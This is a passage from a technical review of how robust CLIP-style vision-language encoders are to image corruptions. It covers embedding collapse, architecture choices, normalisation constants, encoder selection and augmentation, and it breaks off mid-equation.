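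They also measured the entropy of the predictions and the modality gap, which is the distance between the image embeddings and the text embeddings. They calculated the gap as an earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into the other. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The corruptions are at severity 5.

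| Test images | Accuracy | Entropy | Uniformity loss | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 67.0% | 0.75 | 0.513 | 1.291 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.9% | 1.22 | 0.538 | 1.333 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.4% | 0.60 | 0.500 | 1.348 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 1.06 | 0.601 | 1.293 |
| Fog | 34.4% | 1.68 | 0.665 | 1.307 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 3.77 | 0.855 | 1.299 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 23.1% | 2.40 | 0.715 | 1.311 |

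The model was about as accurate on ImageNet-A as on foggy images, but only the foggy images had embeddings much closer together than those of clean images. So low accuracy alone does not explain this collapse in the embeddings.

The modality gap explains little of the variation in accuracy. It was larger for ImageNet-R than for any of the corruptions, yet ImageNet-R had the highest accuracy in the table. Across the 15 corruptions, the published figures give a correlation with accuracy of −0.90 for uniformity loss and only −0.37 for the modality gap. A method that only moves the image embeddings closer to the text embeddings may therefore not fix the main problem.

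These results support variance collapse as an explanation but do not identify a separate cause. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings is exactly twice their variance around the mean, so uniformity loss and total variance measure nearly the same thing. The second study mainly adds a comparison with other hard images.

Adachi and colleagues interpret the collapse as a loss of information. A clean image $X$ becomes a corrupted image $X'$, which the encoder turns into an embedding $Z$. The data processing inequality states that $Z$ cannot contain more information about $X$ than $X'$ does. Writing $H$ for entropy, this gives

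$$
H(Z) \le H(X) + H(Z \mid X) - H(X \mid X').
$$

Severe corruption makes the original image harder to reconstruct, so $H(X \mid X')$ rises. If $H(Z \mid X)$ stays roughly constant, the upper limit on how diverse the embeddings can be falls.

Lowering the limit on diversity does not force diversity to fall, however, and random noise could raise $H(Z \mid X)$ by giving the same photograph a different embedding each time. An image can also lose information without losing its label, since a person can often name the object in a grainy photograph. Adachi and colleagues improved accuracy on every corruption by updating the image encoder during use, so the pixels still contained class information that the original encoder did not extract.

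### Naming the corruption in the prompt

If an image contains fog, a caption that mentions fog might match it better. Adachi and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog". They used GPT-4o to write ten synonyms for each corruption and combined the resulting prompts. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 22.70%, compared with 23.06% for plain prompts such as "a photo of a dog". Accuracy did not improve by as much as one percentage point on any corruption. A general set of 80 prompt templates did slightly better, at 23.97%.

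They then asked the model to name the corruption instead of the object. It was right 23.53% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 types. The model identified fog in 79% of cases and motion blur in 76%, but impulse noise in only 0.23%.

Adachi and colleagues attribute the failed prompts to CLIP's poor grasp of words for image quality. That can't be the whole reason, because naming the fog lowered accuracy on foggy images from 34.4% to 33.4% even though the model usually recognised fog. The toy example suggests another reason. Adding "fog" to every class description gives the texts $(1, 0, c)$ and $(0, 1, c)$, which match the fog equally well, so the extra word doesn't help separate the classes. Scaling the texts to length 1 then shrinks the correct text's lead over the other.

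The weak recognition of noise types is also compatible with a shared corruption signal, because the image encoder may respond consistently to impulse noise even if that response does not match the phrase "impulse noise". Training a small classifier to predict the corruption from the image embeddings would test this more directly.

### Patch size, resolution and pooling

The architecture affects how much noise reaches the embedding. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pre-trained vision models on ImageNet with and without strong Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.2 to 0.44 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). The models were ImageNet classifiers, including fine-tuned CLIP encoders, so the results do not measure zero-shot accuracy.

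Their explanation starts from the fact that the average of $n$ independent noise values has $1/n$ of the variance of one value. A filter that averages a square of $k \times k$ pixels therefore leaves $1/k^2$ of the noise variance, and doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels would cut the remaining variance to a quarter. By the same reasoning, smoothing and shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels across leaves about 34% of the noise variance per pixel.

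Kim and colleagues concluded that larger patches make vision transformers more robust. They counted a model as more robust if its rank among 1,174 models rose when noise was added. Raw accuracy leads to a different conclusion, as the following ViT-B models with the same training recipe and resolution show.

| Patch width | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Points lost | Places gained in the ranking |
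|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 327 |

The model with the largest patches gained the most places in the ranking, but it was the least accurate under noise and lost the most accuracy. It started in 719th place, so it had far more room to rise than the model with 8-pixel patches, which started in 145th. In every matched pair in the main comparison of supervised models, the model with smaller patches was more accurate under noise. Large patches may suppress noise, but they can also blur useful detail, and a trained patch layer does not have to act as a simple average.

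The evidence for lower resolution is stronger. In nine of 12 matched pairs, the lower-resolution model was more accurate under noise, although several differences were below half a percentage point. The largest difference was for a very small transformer, which scored 40.3% under noise at 224 pixels and 30.5% at 384, even though its clean score was lower at 224.

These comparisons use already trained models, but Kim and colleagues also ran controlled experiments in which they trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five small datasets. Wider filters in the first layer and lower resolutions both improved accuracy under noise. Because the researchers changed these features and retrained the networks, the results are causal evidence for ResNets, though not for transformer patch sizes.

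They tested pooling in the same way. Pooling summarises a small region of an internal feature map by its average or maximum. For four equal values with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average has a mean squared error of $0.25\sigma^2$. The maximum has a mean squared error of about $1.55\sigma^2$, because it tends to pick the value with the largest upward error.

Replacing the max pooling near the start of ResNet-50 with average pooling raised accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft and from 26.1% to 26.8% for birds. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the gain for birds is well within the variation between runs. CLIP users have little to gain from this change, because standard vision transformers have no max-pooling layer there and OpenAI's convolutional CLIP encoders already use average pooling.

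### CLIP's normalisation constants

Before an image enters the encoder, the software subtracts a constant $m$ from each colour channel and divides the result by another constant $\sigma$. CLIP uses $\sigma$ values of 0.2686, 0.2613 and 0.2758 for red, green and blue. Many supervised vision transformers use 0.5 for all three channels, a setting known as the Inception constants.

If noise $\eta$ changes an image from $x$ to $x + \eta$, the normalised image changes by

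$$
\frac{x+\eta-m}{\sigma} - \frac{x-m}{\sigma} = \frac{\eta}{\sigma}.
$$

Suppose the encoder never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor $L$. The output can then change by at most $L\lVert\eta\rVert/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest divisor. With the same $L$, the ratio of CLIP's limit to the limit for the Inception constants is

$$
\frac{L/0.2613}{L/0.5} = \frac{0.5}{0.2613} \approx 1.91.
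$$

This figure compares two worst-case limits, so it does not mean that noise changes CLIP's embeddings 1.91 times as much. Dividing by a smaller number also magnifies the differences between a dog and its background, so the signal grows along with the noise. An encoder could also learn smaller first-layer weights that cancel the effect.

In their experiments, Kim and colleagues took pre-trained CLIP encoders, replaced the constants, and fine-tuned the encoders on each of five labelled datasets, adding noise only for testing. They did not repeat the pre-training or show that changing the constants helps a zero-shot model that is otherwise unchanged. Without fine-tuning, the encoder would receive inputs on a scale it had not seen in training, so the constants are not safe to change in a deployed system.

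The table gives test accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 encoder, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Clean, CLIP constants | Clean, Inception constants | Noisy, CLIP constants | Noisy, Inception constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 91.9% | 93.2% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 91.7% | 95.4% | 76.9% | 86.9% |
| Aircraft | 61.9% | 73.4% | 49.1% | 66.0% |
| Birds | 81.8% | 83.3% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
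| Cars | 85.3% | 89.5% | 72.4% | 80.2% |

Accuracy on noisy images rose by 7 to 17 points. A LAION-trained encoder gained more on the pet images, rising from 54.0% to 75.6%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, by 11.5 points on aircraft, so part of the benefit came from more successful fine-tuning in general. But accuracy on noisy images rose more on every dataset. The constants used during fine-tuning therefore affect the result.

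The choice of normalization constants is probably not the main reason that CLIP lags behind supervised models. On the noisy pet images, a supervised transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 92.6% with the Inception constants and 91.9% with CLIP's, a difference of less than a point. CLIP scored about 15 points lower than this model even with the Inception constants, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the training data, the objective or the augmentation.

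Kim and colleagues tried to rule out the pre-trained weights as the cause by transplanting individual blocks from a supervised model into CLIP, which helped little. But a transplanted block no longer matches the layers around it, so this is a poor test of the weights as a whole. The experiment also has a labelling problem, because its figures for the Inception constants are the same as those listed for CLIP's own constants in the main results.

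### Different corruptions, different causes

Explanations based on averaging apply to fine-grained noise but not to changes in brightness, because averaging pixels that are all too bright still gives a value that is too bright. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) sorted corruptions by the scale of the patterns they alter. Brightness and contrast mainly affect broad patterns (low frequencies), defocus blur and pixelation affect intermediate ones, and Gaussian and impulse noise affect fine detail (high frequencies).

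They then compared several properties of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, including fine-tuned CLIP models, with the models' accuracy on altered images. No single property consistently explained robustness. One property, the Jacobian norm, measures how strongly a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input. It rarely predicted accuracy on corrupted images well among CIFAR-10 classifiers that the researchers had made smaller by removing weights. This is another reason to give little weight to the factor of 1.91, which compares only upper limits on that kind of response.

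Variance collapse occurs with all 15 corruptions, so it may have several causes, such as graininess in noisy images and low contrast in foggy ones. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy but not the spread of the embeddings, so it is unknown whether lower resolution or different constants reduce the collapse. Measuring accuracy and spread in the same retrained models would show whether these design choices affect accuracy by reducing the collapse. Lower resolution might prevent the collapse under noise but not under fog.

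## Choosing a pre-trained encoder

Most people who need a robust image encoder cannot afford to train one, so they first have to choose a released model. Some models lose twice as many correct answers to corruption as others of the same nominal size. The reason is hard to identify because released models usually differ in training data, architecture, resolution and training recipe all at once.

### Four ViT-L/14 models on ImageNet-C

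Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on corrupted, masked and restyled images. Their ImageNet-C test covered the 15 standard corruptions and the four development ones, with a sample of 100,000 images at each severity. Their main measure, borrowed from research on adversarial attacks, is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, here called the loss rate:

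$$
F_s = \frac{\text{number of images correct when clean but wrong at severity } s}{\text{number of images correct when clean}}.
$$

A model with clean accuracy $A_{\text{clean}}$ therefore has an accuracy of at least $A_{\text{clean}}(1 - F_s)$ on corrupted images. For example, a model with 75% clean accuracy and a 20% loss rate labels at least 60% of corrupted images correctly. Its actual accuracy is usually a little higher, because corruption occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

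The table gives loss rates for four CLIP-style models with ViT-L/14 image encoders.

| Model | Training pairs | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller dataset | 400 million | 10.4% | 18.7% | 25.8% | 37.9% | 51.6% |
| MetaCLIP, larger dataset | 2.5 billion | 8.5% | 16.1% | 22.0% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| DFN | 2 billion | 6.7% | 13.5% | 19.3% | 28.7% | 41.6% |
| EVA02 | 2 billion | 5.4% | 9.4% | 13.2% | 19.4% | 29.6% |

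EVA02 is the best of the four. At severity 3 it loses about half as many correct answers as the first MetaCLIP model, and its lead in percentage points grows with severity. Zimmerli and colleagues describe the four architectures as identical and attribute EVA02's lead to its training on a mixture of two datasets, LAION-2B and COYO-700M.

That explanation is weak, because EVA02 differs in more than its data. Its transformer encodes patch positions differently and has a different type of feed-forward layer. Before contrastive training, its image encoder had also learned to predict an older CLIP model's features for hidden parts of images. Any of these differences could contribute to the lead.

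The two MetaCLIP models are a closer match because their training images were selected from the web by the same text-based method. The model trained on about six times as much data had a loss rate 3.8 points lower at severity 3. The two still differ slightly because the smaller-data model uses QuickGELU, an approximation of the usual activation function. DFN, whose developers filtered the data with a trained network, did better than the larger-data MetaCLIP model despite using fewer training pairs, so quantity alone does not determine the ranking.

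### More data, better data or a larger model

Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average loss rate of all 36 models over six kinds of altered image, where $D$ is the number of training images and $P$ the number of parameters:

$$
F = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} D - 12.53\log_{10} P.
$$

According to this fit, the share of correct answers lost is 12.5 points lower for a model ten times larger, but less than half a point lower for one trained on ten times more data. A fit to data quantity alone gave a 3.2-point reduction for ten times more data, partly because larger models tend to have larger training sets.

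The formula probably understates how much a particular CLIP design gains from more data. It predicts a gain of less than 0.4 points between the two MetaCLIP models, but their overall averages differ by 2.8 points. The 36 models include supervised classifiers and encoders trained without captions, so the fit doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effects of the type of data and the training method. The fit also uses scores averaged over corruptions, masks, drawings and pasted backgrounds.

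Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared training datasets with the architecture held fixed. Their full study covers 84 zero-shot CLIP models, trained on 3 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. For corruption, they used six effects that depend on scene depth: fog (which thickens with distance from the camera), flash, two focus errors and two kinds of motion blur. The set does not include sensor noise or JPEG compression.

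The table shows their results for ViT-L/14. Average accuracy covers ordinary ImageNet and six test sets with natural changes. Corrupted accuracy covers the six depth-aware corruptions at severity 5. The last two columns give expected calibration error (ECE) before and after adjusting the temperature.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | ECE | ECE, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
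| LAION-400M | 68% | 38% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 42% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| DFN-2B | 78% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 72% | 43% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered | 75% | 46% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Better data selection helped at least as much as more data. Training on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs instead of LAION's 400 million raised accuracy on corrupted images by seven points, while moving from LAION's 400 million to LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs, raised it by four. For the smaller ViT-B/16, the gains were three and two points, respectively. The comparison does not hold everything else constant, such as the length of training, so some of these gains may not come from the data.

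### Does training data explain robustness to corruptions?

In 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* found that CLIP's robustness to natural shifts came mainly from its diverse training images, with captions and the contrastive loss contributing little. Later work by Tu and colleagues, who sorted ImageNet photographs by factors such as pose, background and shape, fits that result. Models trained on LAION subsets of three different sizes followed the same trend, while those trained on OpenAI's data followed another.

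The case for larger training sets is weaker for corruptions. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger training sets were associated with much lower loss rates on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, but the improvement on ImageNet-C was more gradual. They suggest this is because web datasets contain many drawings but few images with these corruptions. Li and colleagues found corrupted-looking images in LAION but did not count them, so such images could still be rare.

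Based on the figures from Tu and colleagues, better data seems to improve corrupted accuracy mostly by making the model better in general. Average accuracy and corrupted accuracy were correlated at 0.99 across the 12 transformers in their comparison of datasets. For example, the models trained on LAION-2B and unfiltered CommonPool-XL both had an average accuracy of 72%, and their corrupted accuracies differed by one point.

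OpenAI's models may be an exception. In another of the study's comparisons, a ViT-L/14 CLIP model also averages 72% but scores 46% under corruption. The matching ViT-B/16 averages 59% and scores 34%. Both models are probably OpenAI's, judging by their other scores, and both lie three to four points above the trend for the 12 transformers. OpenAI's data or its training recipe could be responsible. A proper test of the data's effect would be to train one architecture with one recipe on several datasets, then compare ImageNet-C scores at equal clean accuracy.

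The type of encoder seems to matter less than the data. Tu and colleagues report that convolutional CLIP models are more robust than transformers because their corrupted accuracy rises faster as clean accuracy rises. But a steeper trend does not mean a higher score at every level of clean accuracy. When both were trained on LAION-2B, ConvNeXt-Base (a convolutional encoder) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer) had the same average accuracy and scored 35% and 34% under corruption.

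### Calibration without fine-tuning

How well calibrated a CLIP model's confidence is depends on its training data. In the ViT-L/14 table, ECE ranges from 0.03 to 0.17 for the same architecture. Models trained on LAION-80M, a small subset of LAION, were considerably worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) reached the same conclusion in an earlier study of 51 zero-shot models, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, although the two sets of models overlap. They believe CLIP's reputation for good calibration came mainly from tests of models trained on OpenAI's data.

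Accuracy and calibration do not always improve together. Filtering CommonPool-XL raised average accuracy by three points but increased expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.03 to 0.08. The least accurate ViT-B/16 model (43%) had the lowest ECE of the ViT-B/16 models (0.06).

Most of the error is easy to remove. Temperature scaling replaces the model's temperature with the value that gives the correct labels the highest probability on $n$ labelled calibration images:

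$$
\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\tau(y_i \mid x_i).
$$

Tu and colleagues chose this temperature on half of the ImageNet validation images. It reduced the spread of ECE among the ViT-L/14 models to between 0.03 and 0.06 on the seven test sets. The benefit carried over to difficult natural photographs, but not for the other types of model they tested.

The calibration result may not carry over to corrupted images, since the test did not include ImageNet-C. A shared corruption signal like the one in the earlier toy example would make the model underconfident, but it would be overconfident if corruption caused many high-confidence errors, and no single temperature can correct both.

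### SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder beside self-supervised encoders

Clean accuracy predicts robustness even less well for newer encoders. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder learn from images and captions, as CLIP does, while self-supervised encoders such as Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. The following results come from linear probes trained on ImageNet labels, with the input size set to give 1,024 patches. The last column is a corruption error, so lower is better.

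| Encoder | Learns from captions | Clean ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, G/14 | Yes | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2, g/16 | Yes | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | Yes | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | No | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2, g/14 | No | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | No | 85.9% | 31.2 |

SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are almost equally accurate on clean images but 7.3 points apart on corrupted ones. DINOv3 ranks first and was trained without captions, but so was Web-DINO, which does worse than SigLIP 2, so the absence of captions doesn't explain DINOv3's rank. A model's family doesn't reliably predict its robustness either. EVA02 did best among the four ViT-L/14 models, but the much larger EVA-CLIP comes last in this comparison.

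DINOv3's lead also warrants some caution because its developers ran the comparison and the model is very large. Perception Encoder's training recipe includes image augmentation, which the next section considers separately.

These linear-probe scores are weak evidence of zero-shot accuracy. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it cannot classify images from written descriptions by itself, but DINOv3's developers trained a text encoder to match a smaller version of their model. For a fixed set of classes with labelled examples, a self-supervised encoder is a serious alternative to CLIP. If users need to add new classes by writing their names, their options are mostly models with a text encoder.

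### Six practical domains

The best encoder can also depend on the subject of the images. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN in six domains without fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose suitable corruptions for each domain from a fixed list, based on a description of the domain. For instance, it chose rain for driving but not for medical scans.

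Accuracy here is the average over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. CLIP is the reference model for mCE, so it scores 1.

| Domain | CLIP, clean | SigLIP, clean | ALIGN, clean | SigLIP, mCE | ALIGN, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 74% | 80% | 86% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Food photographs | 86% | 53% | 65% | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| Factory items | 80% | 71% | 80% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Types of medical scan | 97% | 59% | 71% | 3.42 | 2.64 |
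| Facial expressions | 60% | 58% | 65% | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Aerial scenes | 85% | 76% | 75% | 1.77 | 1.75 |

CLIP had the lowest mCE in every domain. The result for driving images is the most useful because choosing by clean accuracy would have led to the wrong model. ALIGN was 12 points more accurate than CLIP on clean driving images but made more errors on corrupted ones.

However, the test does not show that CLIP's training method is better, because the CLIP model was a ViT-L/14 and the SigLIP model was the smaller B/16. SigLIP's 53% on clean food photographs is also surprisingly low. When Tu and colleagues compared models of the same size, SigLIP B/16 averaged 68% and CLIP ViT-B/16 59%, with corrupted accuracies of 38% and 34%. The text prompts or image preprocessing in the six-domain test may have suited CLIP better.

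Koddenbrock and colleagues also compared several of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. ViT-B/16 had a lower mCE than ViT-B/32 on food, factory items and aerial scenes, but a higher one in the other three domains. So the advantage of small patches that Kim and colleagues measured under Gaussian noise does not hold for every task and corruption.

On clean medical scans, a ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU scored 97%, while a version with the standard activation scored 85%. OpenAI released only one ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel images and trained it with QuickGELU, so the second version is probably the same model loaded with the wrong activation. A loading error like this can affect accuracy more than the choice between two good encoders.

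It also casts doubt on the study's comparison of resolutions. The 336-pixel ViT-L/14 had a lower mCE than the standard-activation version in all six domains, but it beat the QuickGELU version in only two. These results are too uncertain to count against the evidence that lower resolution helps with noise.

### Shortlisting an encoder with your own images

The user can use published scores to choose three or four models that fit the available hardware and, if the task needs one, include a text encoder. Before comparing them, the user should reproduce each model's published accuracy on clean images, which will reveal a wrong activation function, image size or set of normalisation constants.

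The first comparison needs no labels. The user photographs the same scenes in good and bad conditions, or degrades good photographs to resemble the camera's worst output, and counts how often each encoder changes its answer. If $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class, $x_i$ a good image and $x_i'$ its degraded version, the flip rate over $n$ pairs is

$$
\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i') \ne \hat y(x_i)\right],
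$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. In the tests of Koddenbrock and colleagues, the correlation between flip rate and accuracy was between −0.75 and −1.00 for every model and domain. This makes the flip rate a good way to find out which conditions harm a particular encoder.

Flip rate is less reliable for ranking encoders, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. In the driving test, SigLIP's flip rate was 12% lower than CLIP's, but its corruption error was 9% higher. It is sensible to drop an encoder whose flip rate is far higher than the others', unless its clean accuracy is also much higher.

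To make the final choice between two encoders, the user can run both on all the degraded images and label only those on which they disagree. When the encoders give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, so that image does not affect the difference in their accuracy.

Suppose encoders A and B disagree on 130 of 500 images. Labelling shows that only A is right on 60, only B is right on 35, and both are wrong on the other 35. A's lead is $(60 - 35)/500$, or 5 percentage points. With $b = 60$ and $c = 35$, the approximate 95% margin of error is

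$$
\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{500}\sqrt{95 - 1.25} \approx 0.038,
$$

or 3.8 points. A is probably better on images like these, but its true lead could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. If the margin had been larger than the lead, the user could label more images or simply take the faster encoder.

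## Adding corruptions or noise during pre-training

Researchers have tried four ways to prepare a CLIP-style model for poor images during pre-training: corrupting the pixels, adding noise to the model's internal vectors, adding a second loss that rewards removing noise, and training on images that an algorithm has altered to fool the model. They mostly tested the resulting image-text models on clean photographs, natural changes or deliberate attacks. The clearest evidence on common corruptions comes from models trained without captions.

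### How a corrupted image changes the loss

Corruption-aware augmentation changes one ingredient of the contrastive loss. If $f$ is the image encoder and $T$ is a random alteration, the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ becomes

$$
s_{ij} = f(T(x_i)) \cdot v_j .
$$

The captions and the rest of the formula stay the same.

The earlier diagram example shows why this can work. The correct text had a probability of 0.993 with the clean picture and 0.258 with the invented noisy version. If the three texts were the captions of a tiny batch, the image-to-caption part of the loss would be $-\ln 0.993 = 0.007$ for the clean picture and $-\ln 0.258 = 1.355$ for the noisy one. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct similarity is $(p-1)/\tau$, or −0.7 for the clean picture and −74 for the noisy one. The noisy picture therefore gives a training signal about 100 times as strong for improving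 the match, while the clean picture gives almost none.

Pre-training can also correct the text embeddings. In the toy example of a shared corruption signal, the text embedding for class 2 pointed partly in the corruption's direction. At $k=2$, an image of class 1 had a similarity of 0.54 to that embedding and only 0.45 to its own class's. Training can fix this error by shrinking the corruption signal in the image embedding or by turning the text embedding away from it. A method that changes only the image encoder can only shrink the signal.

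The mix of clean and noisy images in a batch also matters. Suppose noise lowers an image's similarity to every caption by 0.05. If every image in the batch is noisy, the loss doesn't change, because all the similarities fall by the same amount. In a mixed batch, a noisy dog that scores 0.20 for "a dog" may be compared with a clean cat that scores 0.19. With only these two images and a temperature of 0.01, the model matches the caption to the dog with a probability of 73%, compared with 99.8% if both images were noisy. Mixed batches therefore push the model to put clean and noisy images on the same scale. This matters more for searching a photo collection than for zero-shot classification, which compares texts for one image at a time.

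### When the caption stops being true

Altering an image can make its caption false. If colour jitter (a random change of colours) turns a red car blue, the loss still pulls the image's embedding towards that of "a red car".

Suppose half the cars in the training data are red and half are blue, with captions that name the colour, and that jitter swaps the colours in a fraction $q$ of the pictures. A car that looks red then has a "red" caption with probability $1-q$. No encoder can tell which cars have changed, so the lowest possible average loss for choosing between the two captions is

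$$
-(1-q)\ln(1-q) - q\ln q .
$$

This is zero without jitter, 0.33 when $q = 0.1$, and 0.69 when $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0.5$, colour carries no information about the caption, so the encoder does best to ignore it. A user who later searches for a red car would get blue ones as well. ImageNet accuracy would barely fall, since few of the class names mention a colour.

Some common corruptions cause this conflict more often than others. Captions rarely mention sensor noise, so "a dog" still describes a grainy photo of a dog. But darkening an image can contradict "a sunny beach", and adding fog can contradict "a clear day". Heavy corruption can also remove the details a caption describes, even when the caption remains true. Once blur has erased the markings that identify a dog's breed, the model can only learn to guess the breed from the background or from how common it is.

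Rewriting the caption as "a dog in fog" would make the pair accurate, but it would also reward the encoder for registering the fog. A more promising approach is to pair the caption only with the original image and make a corrupted copy follow the original's embedding. For $M$ copies, the loss would be

$$
L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1 - \cos\left(f(T(x_i)),\, f(x_i)\right)\right],
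$$

where $L$ is the usual contrastive loss on the original images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Treating $f(x_i)$ as a fixed target in that term prevents the model from lowering the loss by making the clean embedding worse. Colour jitter would still teach the encoder to ignore colour, so the choice of alterations continues to matter.

Meta's *Perception Encoder* already uses this design with masked patches instead of corruptions. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) worried that applying the contrastive loss to masked images would harm the model on complete ones, so they copied one-sixteenth of each batch, masked parts of the copies, and trained the model to give the masked patches the same output features as those patches have in the full image. Replacing the mask with noise or blur would require only a small code change, but it is an open question whether it would work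 as well.

### Augmentation in recent training recipes

Bolya and colleagues also tested ordinary augmentation. They started with a standard CLIP recipe for a ViT-L/14 encoder and made successive changes, keeping the 2.3 billion training pairs and the approximate computing budget fixed. The seventh added heavy random cropping, brightness and saturation jitter, and horizontal flips. It raised their robustness average by 0.7 points and accuracy on ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, by 2.4 points.

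The average covers six test sets: ordinary ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The result concerns natural changes, because none of these sets contains the noise, blur, weather or digital corruptions of ImageNet-C. ObjectNet accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7-point gain, and the other five sets gained about 0.36 points each on average. Some other changes helped more, such as doubling the batch size while training on twice as many samples (1.1 points) and raising the final image resolution (1.4 points).

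This ablation (a test that adds or removes one component) cannot explain why the largest Perception Encoder did so much better than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C in the earlier comparison, because the recipes differ in too many other ways. Bolya and colleagues say that jitter helps with low light, which is plausible for the brightness corruption, but they give no figure. Their choice of jitter also reduces the caption problem, because changing saturation can make a red car greyer or more vivid without making it blue.

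Meta's later Xray-Visual model adds Gaussian blur to the same augmentations, because the photographs and videos it handles are often blurred or heavily compressed. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, report that the augmentations together raised accuracy from 87.3% to 87.6% on ImageNet and from 75.4% to 76.1% on Kinetics-700, a set of video clips of human actions. The share due to blur is unknown. Xray-Visual's entry is blank in a table of ImageNet-C scores for other encoders, so the published results do not show whether adding blur made the model better at recognising blurred images.

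The strongest gain from augmentation in an image-text model comes from an older experiment, which found another way to stop altered images from conflicting with their captions. Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), in *MobileCLIP*, note that CLIP recipes often keep augmentation light so that images still match their captions. Apple's MobileCLIP learns from larger CLIP models, its teachers, as well as from captions, and the teachers receive the same altered images as the student. For each batch, the teachers and the student compute image-caption similarities and convert them into probabilities, and the distillation loss penalises the difference. If an alteration makes a red car look blue, the teachers can give "a red car" a lower probability, so the student does not have to treat the caption as fully correct.

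With a ViT-B/16 encoder and 12.8 million image-caption pairs, strong augmentation raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 54.5% to 59.3%. On Flickr30k, which tests matching between photographs and captions, the score rose from 66.1% to 70.5%. Both runs used only the distillation loss, without the ordinary contrastive loss, and the published summary has no results for strong augmentation without distillation. These gains therefore don't show that augmentation would help normal CLIP training by the same amount.

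Both scores also come from clean images. Vasu and colleagues report a separate average for changed ImageNet images, but it again covers natural changes and unusual photographs. The method has a weakness under severe noise, because a teacher that mistakes a dog in a noisy image for a cat passes the mistake to the student. The teachers were two ViT-L/14 CLIP models, so they probably have some of the weaknesses that the student needs to avoid.

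Reusing their dataset adds no training time because it already stores the teachers' embeddings, computed once, along with the settings for each random alteration. Running the teachers and a captioning model during training would have made it 16 times slower. Accuracy nearly stopped improving at five alterations per image, which suggests that a stored set of corruptions would not need to be very large.

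### Noise after the patch layer

Training can also add noise to the model's internal vectors instead of the pixels. The first layer of a vision transformer multiplies the pixel values in each patch by a matrix $P$, producing a vector called a patch embedding. Later layers combine the patch embeddings into the image embedding that CLIP compares with text. In *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that training noise should go into the patch embeddings because $P$ distorts noise added to the pixels.

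Let $\epsilon$ be pixel noise with variance $\sigma^2$, independent for every pixel value. The first layer turns $x + \epsilon$ into $Px + P\epsilon$, so the noise in the patch embedding is $P\epsilon$. Its covariance, which describes how strong the noise is in each direction, is

$$
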